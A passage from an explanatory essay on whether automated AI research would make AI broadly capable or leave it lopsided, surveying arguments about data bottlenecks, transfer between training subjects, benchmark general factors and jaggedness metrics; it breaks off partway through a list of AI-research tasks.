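Computing power for training could also be a limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that many past algorithmic improvements worked best in very large training runs. In the extreme case, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms but see little benefit until someone built enough chips to use them.

Skill can ease these shortages. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests with the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-off gain of this kind does not change the conditions for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, which requires judging which results will hold at full scale. If that judgement lags, a shortage of computing power will be harder to overcome.

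## Could AI become a superb AI researcher and little else?

Even if no bottleneck stops the loop and AI becomes far better than people at AI research, it could still be mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. This may soon matter in practice. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. Such a system's other abilities would depend on whether the improvements that make AI a better researcher also make it better at everything else.

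### Abilities that receive gains but return none

Cunningham and colleagues separate research abilities, which improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but broad abilities don't help to improve the algorithms further.

Whether progress in algorithms accelerates therefore depends on only two effects of better algorithms. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they raise the research abilities used to find it. Progress accelerates if the elasticities of these effects add up to more than one.

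For broad abilities to accelerate too, the total must still exceed one after an extra term, the "superelasticity", is added. This term measures how the effect of algorithmic progress on broad abilities changes as algorithms improve. If a one per cent improvement in algorithms raises broad abilities by 0.5 per cent now but by only 0.25 per cent later, the effect is shrinking, so the term is negative.

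For example, suppose the loop terms add up to 1.2 and the extra term is −0.3. Each one per cent improvement in algorithms makes algorithms grow 0.2 per cent faster, but cuts the share of the gain that reaches broad abilities by 0.3 per cent. The total is 0.9, below one, so the growth of broad abilities slows down even as algorithms accelerate. The starting values in the table are illustrative.

| Level of algorithms | Years taken | Yearly growth of algorithms | Gain in broad abilities from 1% better algorithms | Yearly growth of broad abilities | Level of broad abilities |
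|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 158% | 0.25% | 40% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 251% | 0.13% | 32% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 398% | 0.06% | 25% | 4.3 |

In this example, algorithms become infinitely good after five years, but broad abilities never rise more than about 5.3-fold.

Nobody has measured the extra term for broad abilities. Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that it is close to zero for AI capabilities as a whole. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about the same amount each time computing power has grown by a given factor, and they assume that better algorithms work like more computing power. But benchmarks can only include work that somebody knows how to score, so the index could rise steadily while abilities that nobody can test lag behind.

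Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect a negative term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary scaling might make AI superhuman at improving algorithms while a shortage of data holds it back elsewhere. They consider an acceleration in research abilities alone more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities, but they call their clean division between the two a strong simplification.

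### No practice without data

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, explains why data might be so hard to get. His argument has five steps:

1. Most skills come only from practice.
2. Practice requires data, and for most skills AI companies do not have them.
3. Learning more from each example does not help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing examples.
5. For most work outside coding, the data will therefore appear only as people use AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

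The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in an isolated data centre to score better and better on its tests. It would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but its skills would not work outside the laboratory.

Reed's main evidence that AI needs practice is its jaggedness. Language models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while they were still far from able to practise law. AI companies also buy large numbers of training environments, simulated settings in which a model practises a task and earns rewards. Mechanize, which makes them, describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. Reed argues that if this kind of training generalised well, companies would have demonstrated it by now. This evidence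 is indirect, since companies might buy narrow environments simply because they are the quickest way to improve the next product.

Reed's explanation of why the data are missing is more convincing. The internet contains a lot of writing *about* most jobs, but hardly any record of people doing them step by step. Code is the main exception, because the program is the work itself. He compares current training for most other work to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which can write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but is not very good at playing it.

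Some data don't exist yet. For example, nobody can record how customers respond to a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he admits that he may not fully understand it. He concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not produce such data, because it would have to know preferences that people have not yet revealed. This objection is strong for simulations of markets and elections, but weaker for tasks such as handling objects, where the laws of physics are already known.

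Reed calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. He also accepts that AI companies could work around the lack of data by recreating parts of the economy, for example by building factories and recording the workers, but he expects this to be slow and expensive too. He makes an exception for coding and some marketing, communications and legal work, because AI companies can practise on their own business.

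### Data are not the only obstacle

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives four reasons why AI's abilities may stay uneven:

- Some work is hard to check. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good. Even planning children's summer holidays involves so many preferences, friends and timetables that it would be hard to define a score.
- Some work depends on context that is hard to give to a model. A programmer can paste in a whole code base. A colleague of Toner's who manages university grants has to know which guidance is out of date, whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email or phone them.
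- Some users of AI have opponents. Nobody is trying to sabotage a typical scientist's AI assistant, but a military system faces an enemy with every reason to make it fail.
- Some work is physical, and physical experience also helps with work that people can do remotely. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without such experience matching a chemist who gives advice by video call after 40 or 50 years in laboratories.

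More data would help with several of these problems, but opponents adapt to whatever the AI learns, and they may have better AI too.

Toner expects AI to keep improving, probably in most of these areas, and does not claim that any of the obstacles is permanent. She says that people who expect automated research to end jaggedness might be right. She also thinks that lasting jaggedness is consistent with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with great disruption in the short run. Her main point is that the order in which abilities arrive and the gaps between them matter.

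### The case that automated researchers would fix the rest

Several influential forecasts assume that these gaps would be short. According to Reed, *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, predicts that fully automated coding would lead within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Reed finds the same idea in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, in which data centres full of automated researchers improve their algorithms until they can solve robotics, drone warfare and everything else. He also attributes the idea to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade.

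These forecasts illustrate the view but do not test it. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which can expose gaps in a story but cannot show how well AI will generalise. Toner considers a chart by Aschenbrenner the clearest example of someone expecting jaggedness to disappear. It compares GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. The comparison implies that AI's abilities rise together, as a child's roughly do.

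The mechanism behind the forecasts is more specific. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in an AI news publication, describes it as follows:

1. AI becomes good enough at coding and AI research to automate its own development.
2. It creates artificial data and training environments for the next generation of models.
3. Those models help to find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does.
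4. AI uses that algorithm to learn other fields, mostly from artificial data, with a small amount of real data to check the results.

People already learn this efficiently, so we know it is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed far more practice.

The most careful defence of this view is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. The transformer design, developed for text, also works for sounds and images. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet people can use it to learn string theory. Automated researchers would therefore only need to find an excellent learning algorithm, rather than teach AI every profession.

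Forethought expects two data problems to slow the explosion. The first is that companies now improve their data largely by copying human experts, so once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to make better examples by itself. The second is what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and a model that needs many examples may be worse than a person at using its own invention.

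Neither problem necessarily prevents acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If missing data make each take 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each is still faster than the last. This reasoning requires the proportional slowdown to stay roughly constant. If missing data instead made the first advance take twice as long, the second four times as long and the third eight times as long, each would take 24 months, and progress would not accelerate.

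The paradigm tax also gives some reason to doubt that AI would remain lopsided. Because of this tax, AI research itself requires learning from few examples, so automated researchers would have to improve this ability to continue their work. The improved ability could then be used in medicine and law too. Forethought still expects abilities in distant fields to improve much more slowly during the explosion and catch up afterwards, once AI can learn from data in each field.

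### Can better learning replace more data?

Reed doubts that AI companies have a good record of improving sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. He attributes many of their apparent gains to better data. Forethought accepts that better data could explain much of the gains, but argues that a sufficiently good learning algorithm would need only as many examples as a person does, perhaps fewer, and that companies could gather those examples in a few months.

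Reed replies that learning more efficiently doesn't help if there are no examples to learn from. The data that AI companies have now contains none, but workplaces provide enough for new employees to learn their jobs. An AI could learn there too if it learned as efficiently as people do. It would still have to leave the data centre, as Reed says, but the delay might be short.

How quickly AI could learn a job depends on the kind of experience the job requires. If a job takes 2,000 hours to learn, a thousand copies of an AI could collect that much experience in two hours and pool it. But they could not find out in two hours how a decision turns out a year later. Many copies could therefore learn to handle customer complaints much sooner than they could learn to run a company.

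Reed told Transformer that data would slow AI research as well, because much of it depends on knowledge people have never written down. Even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he thinks AI companies would need months of recordings, fail at first and have to learn how to use them. Such small delays could add years. Forethought answers that AI companies have full access to their own research, so they can see exactly where a model fails and make training material for that weakness, with help from human experts at first.

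Those experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, gives the example of teaching models to resist instructions hidden by attackers. Only a few people are skilled enough to design the attacks, and he says companies that rush the work will "just produce slop". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks "the market economy will find a way" round such shortages. McIntyre is describing the present, and he says the bottleneck could eventually ease. Automated researchers might help by developing the expertise themselves.

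### Could AI practise in simulations?

Simulation works very well in some fields. AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours by playing against itself. AI can also write math problems, keep those whose answers it can verify, and train on them.

Sceptics argue that in messier work, a model has to understand a job to simulate it well, but needs data from the job to understand it. Transformer cites self-driving cars as a warning. Their developers used a similar cycle of practice and improvement, but it took decades, partly because each round had to be safe on real roads.

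Forethought's distinction between models and learning algorithms suggests a response to the sceptics' objection. A simulated law firm might get the law wrong and still be useful, because its purpose would be to reward AI for learning unfamiliar rules quickly. The AI could learn the correct law later from real cases. The objection is therefore weaker against using simulations to find a better way to learn than against using them to teach a job.

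### Could AI learn on the job?

If AI could keep learning after its release, it would not need to be good at everything beforehand. Reed questions whether isolated researchers could develop AI that learns this way. He thinks they would need a wide range of real problems to tell which of two learning algorithms was better. If their tests were a poor guide to real work, they might choose the worse one.

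Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer well and that AI would have some real tasks to check them on. Its examples do not all support this equally. Chess and Go have fixed rules, perfect simulators and clear winners, so success in both shows little about management or diplomacy. The transformer has worked in very different fields, but people usually had to supply a large new dataset each time. Human learning is the best example because people do learn new fields from few examples, though a physicist still needs years of study and a great deal of correction from others.

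It therefore seems likely that one excellent learning algorithm could serve many fields, but much less certain that AI would master them within months. Some delays would remain. Even Amodei accepts that AI would have to wait for experiments that cannot run in parallel, and Transformer points out that it might take 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Transformer concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about timing. One expects the world to begin transforming within months of automated AI research, and the other expects this to begin perhaps five or twenty years afterwards, or even later.

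### How automation could spread from task to task

AI could also become broad gradually, without a breakthrough in learning. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which doing any task produces data about it. The data make AI more productive at that task and at related ones, and businesses automate a task once AI can do it more cheaply than people. The productivity of AI at a task is:

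f × (effective data)^η

Effective data include the task's own data and data that spill over from other tasks. *f* measures how useful data are for the task, and η, which lies between zero and one, measures how much extra data help. If η is 0.2, doubling effective data makes AI about 15 per cent more productive.

Without spillovers, the economy can stay lopsided forever if tasks are very easy to substitute for one another and differ enough in how much they benefit from data. Businesses then concentrate their machines on the tasks where AI is already good, which produces more data for those tasks and makes AI even better at them. With η at 0.2, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, must exceed 5 for this to happen. Below that, a shortage of the neglected tasks makes it worthwhile to do more of them, and automation eventually reaches almost all tasks.

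Spillovers remove the lopsided outcome in the long run if data from each task can help with every other task, directly or through a chain. In such a chain, data from programming might help with data analysis, which might help with accounting, which might help with management. With such spillovers, automation eventually reaches almost every task, however easy substitution is.

The long run could be extremely long. In the version without spillovers, if the number of machines is fixed and σ is below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to:

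time^(−η/(1−η))

With η at 0.2, the exponent is −0.25, so the human share of tasks halves each time the total elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people still did 10 per cent of tasks after 5 years, they would do 5 per cent after 80. In the paper's simulations, spillovers make automation happen earlier but don't change its slow long-run pace. If growing output pays for more machines, however, the economy can become fully automated, and its output infinite, within a finite time, even without spillovers.

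Farboodi and colleagues also consider a case close to the subject of this section. A "core" of tasks, such as programming, shares data freely within itself but passes little to the "periphery", the rest of the economy. AI takes over the core first. Stronger sharing within the core can then delay automation elsewhere, because machines become more valuable where they already are. Before businesses automate the periphery, AI's productivity there must reach a threshold proportional to:

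(productivity in the core)^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is 2, a hundredfold improvement in the core raises this threshold tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the same improvement lowers it to a hundredth of its former level, because the core's output becomes so plentiful that machines are worth more elsewhere. A superb core therefore delays the automation of other work only if its output can replace the output of that work. Software is a poor substitute for nursing, so better software would make automating nursing more worthwhile, although it would not by itself make AI a good nurse.

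The model leaves out some obstacles to this spread. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* points out that not every worker produces data that AI can use, that labour protections may restrict its collection, and that real models retain some error no matter how much data they get, whereas productivity in this model can rise without limit. On the other hand, the model keeps η constant, so it also excludes the discovery that Forethought's argument depends on, a much better way to learn from data.

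### What a lopsided AI could still do

An AI that was superb at research and weak at most other work could still transform large parts of the world. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress in research abilities to extend to other work that is easy to check, including software development and mathematics. Such an AI might solve famous mathematical problems and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields progressed slowly.

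The owners of such an AI could become very powerful. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could grow into a large gap between companies or countries. Toner thinks teams of people and AI may remain important for a long time, because people can make up for AI's weaknesses. For example, a government with an unrivalled AI programmer could use its own diplomats and soldiers, so the AI's inability to negotiate or fight would hardly limit what the government could do with it.

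A lopsided AI might not stay lopsided. While trying to improve its benchmark scores, it might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning during use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest such a discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Society would then have little time to prepare for abilities that had seemed far away.

The lagging abilities might include some that people need for protection. Toner's examples are using AI for safety research and for defence against biological and cyber attacks. She argues for pushing these abilities forward now, because dangerous ones could arrive first if progress is uneven. Waiting for better AI might make sense if all abilities improved together.

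## Do AI abilities rise together or one at a time?

So far, AI's scores on very different tests have mostly risen together. Models that do well at mathematics usually do well at coding and science questions too. The scores are so closely correlated that Epoch AI can summarise them in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Scores could rise together because improving one ability improves the others, or because developers work on all of them at once. In the first case, an AI that concentrated on AI research would also get better at other work. In the second, any ability that automated researchers neglected would stay roughly where it was.

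### Putting many tests on one scale

The index combines 41 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of them, and a benchmark no longer separates new models once they all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore links benchmarks through the models they share. If several models score 90 per cent on one benchmark and 30 per cent on another, the second is harder. With enough of these comparisons, Epoch AI can place every model and benchmark on the same scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI's capabilities, identifies the technique as item-response theory, which estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together.

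A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent.

Epoch AI's index uses arbitrary units, set by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI reports that after September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the best score rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

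A single scale makes sense only if different benchmarks rank models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test does.

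### How much does one factor explain?

Researchers often use principal component analysis to find out how far one number can stand in for many scores:

1. They rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
2. They find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. They divide its variance by the total variance of all the scores.

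If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With twelve unrelated benchmarks, the share is 8 per cent. It rises to 54 per cent if *r* is 0.5 and to 81 per cent if *r* is 0.79. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found a share close to 81 per cent for twelve benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.79.

Other studies that find one dominant factor include *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

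| Source | Data | Share of variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% |
| Zhu | 12 benchmarks, 96 models and settings | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Human intelligence tests, as Krakauer reports them | Many sets of tests | Typically 40–60% |

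The high figures do not mean that AI is more generally intelligent than people. A high share is easier to get with few benchmarks, since even two unrelated ones would give 50 per cent. The choice of benchmarks also affects the share. Krakauer's five benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, science and code. Zhu left out the only benchmark that required models to process images, because including it would have cut the sample from 96 to at most 66.

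### How scores can rise together without transfer

Suppose a company has separate teams for coding and translation, and neither team's work helps the other. Its models score 20, 40 and 60 on a coding test in three successive years, and 30, 50 and 70 on a translation test. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, so a single factor explains all the variance, even though neither ability helped improve the other.

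Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each model's score with the score predicted from its release date. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. In Zhu's analysis, the main factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that change is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that the dominant factor in an older collection of scores seemed to mainly reflect the models' size. It disappeared when his statistical model took size into account.

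Scores on different benchmarks therefore still agree somewhat among models of the same age, but transfer may not be the reason. A company with more chips and data than its rivals can train its models better in every subject. But adjusting for release date may also remove real transfer, because abilities that improved one another would rise over time too.

Epoch AI describes two extremes. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they do so because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

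A smaller pattern in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent world. Models score high on the next component after the general factor if they do well at operating computers and completing office tasks but poorly at vision and very hard mathematics. The highest scorers were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on coding agents. That work did not also make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence, and the component is only borderline significant.

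Krakauer thinks the general factor may be breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, but the later group has only four models. He also reports that once he removed the general factor from five benchmarks, most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. However, removing a shared average from five equally variable scores forces the remainders to sum to zero, which by itself makes their average correlation −0.25, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

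### The same puzzle in human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to general intelligence, which he called *g*. As Krakauer points out, the correlations show that *g* is a useful summary, but not that any single ability causes people to do well.

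One alternative is the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, each skill starts out separate and grows towards its own limit, but skills help one another to grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. With two skills, the final levels are:

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

*K* is the level that each skill would reach alone, and *m* is how much the skills help each other. If the two *K* values are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the final skills is 2m/(1 + m²). When *m* is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, even though the people in the model have no general intelligence.

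Mutualism predicts that improving one skill will raise the other. If *m* is 0.3 and teaching raises K₁ by 10 points, the first skill rises by 11 points and the second by 3.3. In the example of the two separate teams, improving coding would leave translation unchanged. Researchers can rarely improve one human ability in isolation and measure the effect on the others, but they can do this with an AI model.

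### Training on one subject and testing on others

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *When Domains Interact*. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, each on 5,000 problems in a single subject. The logic problems were about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained.

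| Training subject | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Science | 21 | 27 | 4 | 2 |
| Logic | 24 | 13 | 77 | 3 |
| Puzzles | 18 | 19 | 13 | 27 |

Every kind of training improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did, but training on other subjects did little to improve its performance on logic or puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so practice of any kind helped it use what it knew.

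Some of the apparent transfer may be weaker still. Each question on the science test has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The model started at about 10 per cent, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics it scored 20 per cent, which is still worse than guessing, so the gain is not evidence that mathematics taught the model any science.

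Training a model in one subject can also make it worse at another. A model trained on science scored 38 per cent on a science test, but only 25 per cent after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 41 per cent. Mixing mathematics, science and logic also avoided the loss, and produced better results in science and logic than training on either alone. Developers who train on many subjects at once may therefore improve abilities together, even where training in one subject does little for the others.

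Hu et al. (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Breaking Barriers* by comparing many publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning and by training models on single subjects. Gains were large on tasks like those in training but could vanish on tasks that required a different pattern of reasoning. Even within mathematics, the reasoning approach seems to matter more than the topic. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), examples that used the same approach as the test problems helped more than examples on the same topic in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 points in one experiment and 14.3 in another.

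### Copying solutions and practising

A model's training method can matter as much as the material it is trained on. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, whereas in reinforcement learning it practises on problems.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics problems and the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Supervised training on a larger model's solutions lowered the Qwen model's score on a coding test from 30 to 22 per cent, and on a test of following instructions from 69 to 42. Reinforcement learning raised the coding score to 41 per cent and left the instruction-following score almost unchanged at 70. The paper's larger survey, of more than 20 models, showed the same contrast.

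*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on mathematics problems from the same collection and added Google's Gemma model. Each cell shows the percentage scores before training, after supervised training and after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14, 49, 25 | 17, 24, 22 |
| Coding | 29, 19, 35 | 31, 9, 31 |
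| Graduate-level science | 42, 56, 47 | 38, 33, 36 |
| Using software tools | 31, 4, 23 | 43, 9, 53 |
| Following instructions | 66, 22, 60 | 69, 24, 68 |

Reinforcement learning still did less damage than supervised training, but its benefits were much less general than the earlier study suggested. It made Qwen worse at using tools and Gemma better, although both were trained on the same problems.

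The two studies also show how easily testing methods can exaggerate transfer. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on a planning test from 11 to 65 per cent. Cheng and colleagues reported a similar final score, 66 per cent, but in their tests the same model had scored 54 per cent before training. Most of the gain that Huan and colleagues found therefore probably came from how they ran or marked the test.

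Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating a model's choice of strategy from its skill at carrying the strategy out. In their theory, reinforcement learning makes a model favour strategies that worked in training. Suppose a model facing a new task chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and training on mathematics then eliminates C. The model now chooses A 62.5 per cent of the time and B 37.5 per cent. The training has helped if only A works on the new task. If only C works, the model can no longer do the task, even though it has become better at mathematics.

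Their tests show some signs of this narrowing. After reinforcement learning, Qwen's success rate on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16 to 33 per cent on a single try. But when it had 1,024 tries at each problem, the share it solved at least once fell from 90 to 83 per cent. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, that share rose from 34 to 51 per cent.

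Supervised training does not always cause the damage seen in these experiments. *ROSS* (2026) reports that a model trained to copy its own successful mathematics solutions also improved at coding and following instructions. Copying another model's solutions may therefore be more harmful than copying one's own, which would also explain why Gemma's performance fell more than Qwen's when they were trained on solutions from a larger Qwen model. Imitation may still improve other skills less than reinforcement learning does. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a small model trained to find examples that disprove false theorems improved on ordinary mathematics tests during reinforcement learning, not during the earlier imitation training.

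Most of these experiments used short training runs and models far smaller than the best ones. Larger models may transfer more. The experiments do show that transfer between subjects is real but uneven. It is close to zero for some pairs of subjects and negative for others, so transfer of this kind cannot by itself explain a strong general factor across benchmarks.

### Simple questions that the best models miss

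High average scores can hide persistent weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved the original, and chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

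The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often each model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure, which requires sixteen correct answers in a row.

Part of the drop occurs because small chances of error add up over sixteen answers. But the errors are not independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8 per cent of the time, and if its mistakes fell at random, it would pass about 70 per cent of the families. It passed 92.4 per cent because its mistakes cluster on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, which trying again would not fix.

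Errors in visual perception caused about 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning did little to fix this. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55 to 98 per cent for mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent for vision.

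People were most accurate on vision questions and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while the models showed the opposite pattern. People answered 91 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly, a lower share than the best models got right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not test whether people would be consistent across the variants.

Other tests give very different impressions of how well AI models interpret images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set tasks that require repeatedly examining an image, such as counting its separate regions. People scored 96 per cent, while the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 11 per cent. Developers have since released stronger models.

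In *FlowBench* (2026), by contrast, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than people at judging distances and positions. It correctly answered 94 per cent of questions about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87 per cent for people, and its lead was larger on questions about how many objects are near something. However, the people and models answered different sets of questions. GPT-6 Astra has no special component for three-dimensional geometry, which suggests that general-purpose models can sometimes acquire abilities that seemed to need a specialised design. *FlowBench* does not establish whether the ability came from larger models, relevant training data or something else. Even so, "vision" seems to be a collection of abilities that can improve at different speeds.

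### Level, spread and the weakest ability

Whether AI is becoming more balanced depends partly on what "balanced" means. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring each ability against people:

z = (AI's score − average human score) / standard deviation of human scores

The average of the *z* values is the AI's overall level. Their standard deviation is the jaggedness index, which is zero if the AI has the same *z* value for every skill. This table uses made-up values for an AI with two skills.

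| Change | Strong skill | Weak skill | Level | Spread | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both improve equally | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the strong skill improves | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Only the weak skill improves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The strong skill improves and the weak one declines | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |

The level rises in all four cases, but the spread and the weakest skill can each rise or fall. So we can't conclude from a rising Epoch Capabilities Index that the gaps between skills are closing.

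Morris and colleagues illustrate their method with Google's Gemini models. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, *z* rose from 1.99 to 2.29 in mathematics and from −1.02 to 0.47 in visual reasoning. The level went up and the jaggedness index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. Two tests are too few to describe a model's abilities in general. The method also caps each *z* value, at 3 in their example, so an AI already far better than people at mathematics could improve further without appearing more jagged.

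Coey argued in *On Jaggedness* (May 2026) that the gap between AI's best and worst performance was widening, because the best kept rising while the worst stayed well below the human level. The results of *Humanity's First Exam* suggest the opposite, at least for simple questions. The table shows the share of families that successive models passed on the stricter measure.

| Model | Mathematics and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision | Gap between best and worst |
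|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71% | 82% | 33% | 31% | 51 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 62% | 21 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% | 19 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 9 points |

In both pairs, vision, the weakest ability, improved more than mathematics, so the spread shrank. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because a mathematics score of 93 per cent has little room to rise. On a harder mathematics test, the gap might have widened. Still, vision improved greatly from one model to the next, which is evidence against the idea that AI's weaknesses are fixed.

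A self-improvement loop depends most on the weakest skill AI research requires if other skills can't compensate for it, and more on the overall skill level if they can. General benchmarks are a poor guide either way, because they test many abilities that AI research does not need and give little weight to some that it does, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

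## How much of AI research can AI do now?

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies and carries out many of their experiments. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories:

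1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to spend resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering plans.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training and tests.
5. Analyse experiments and models.
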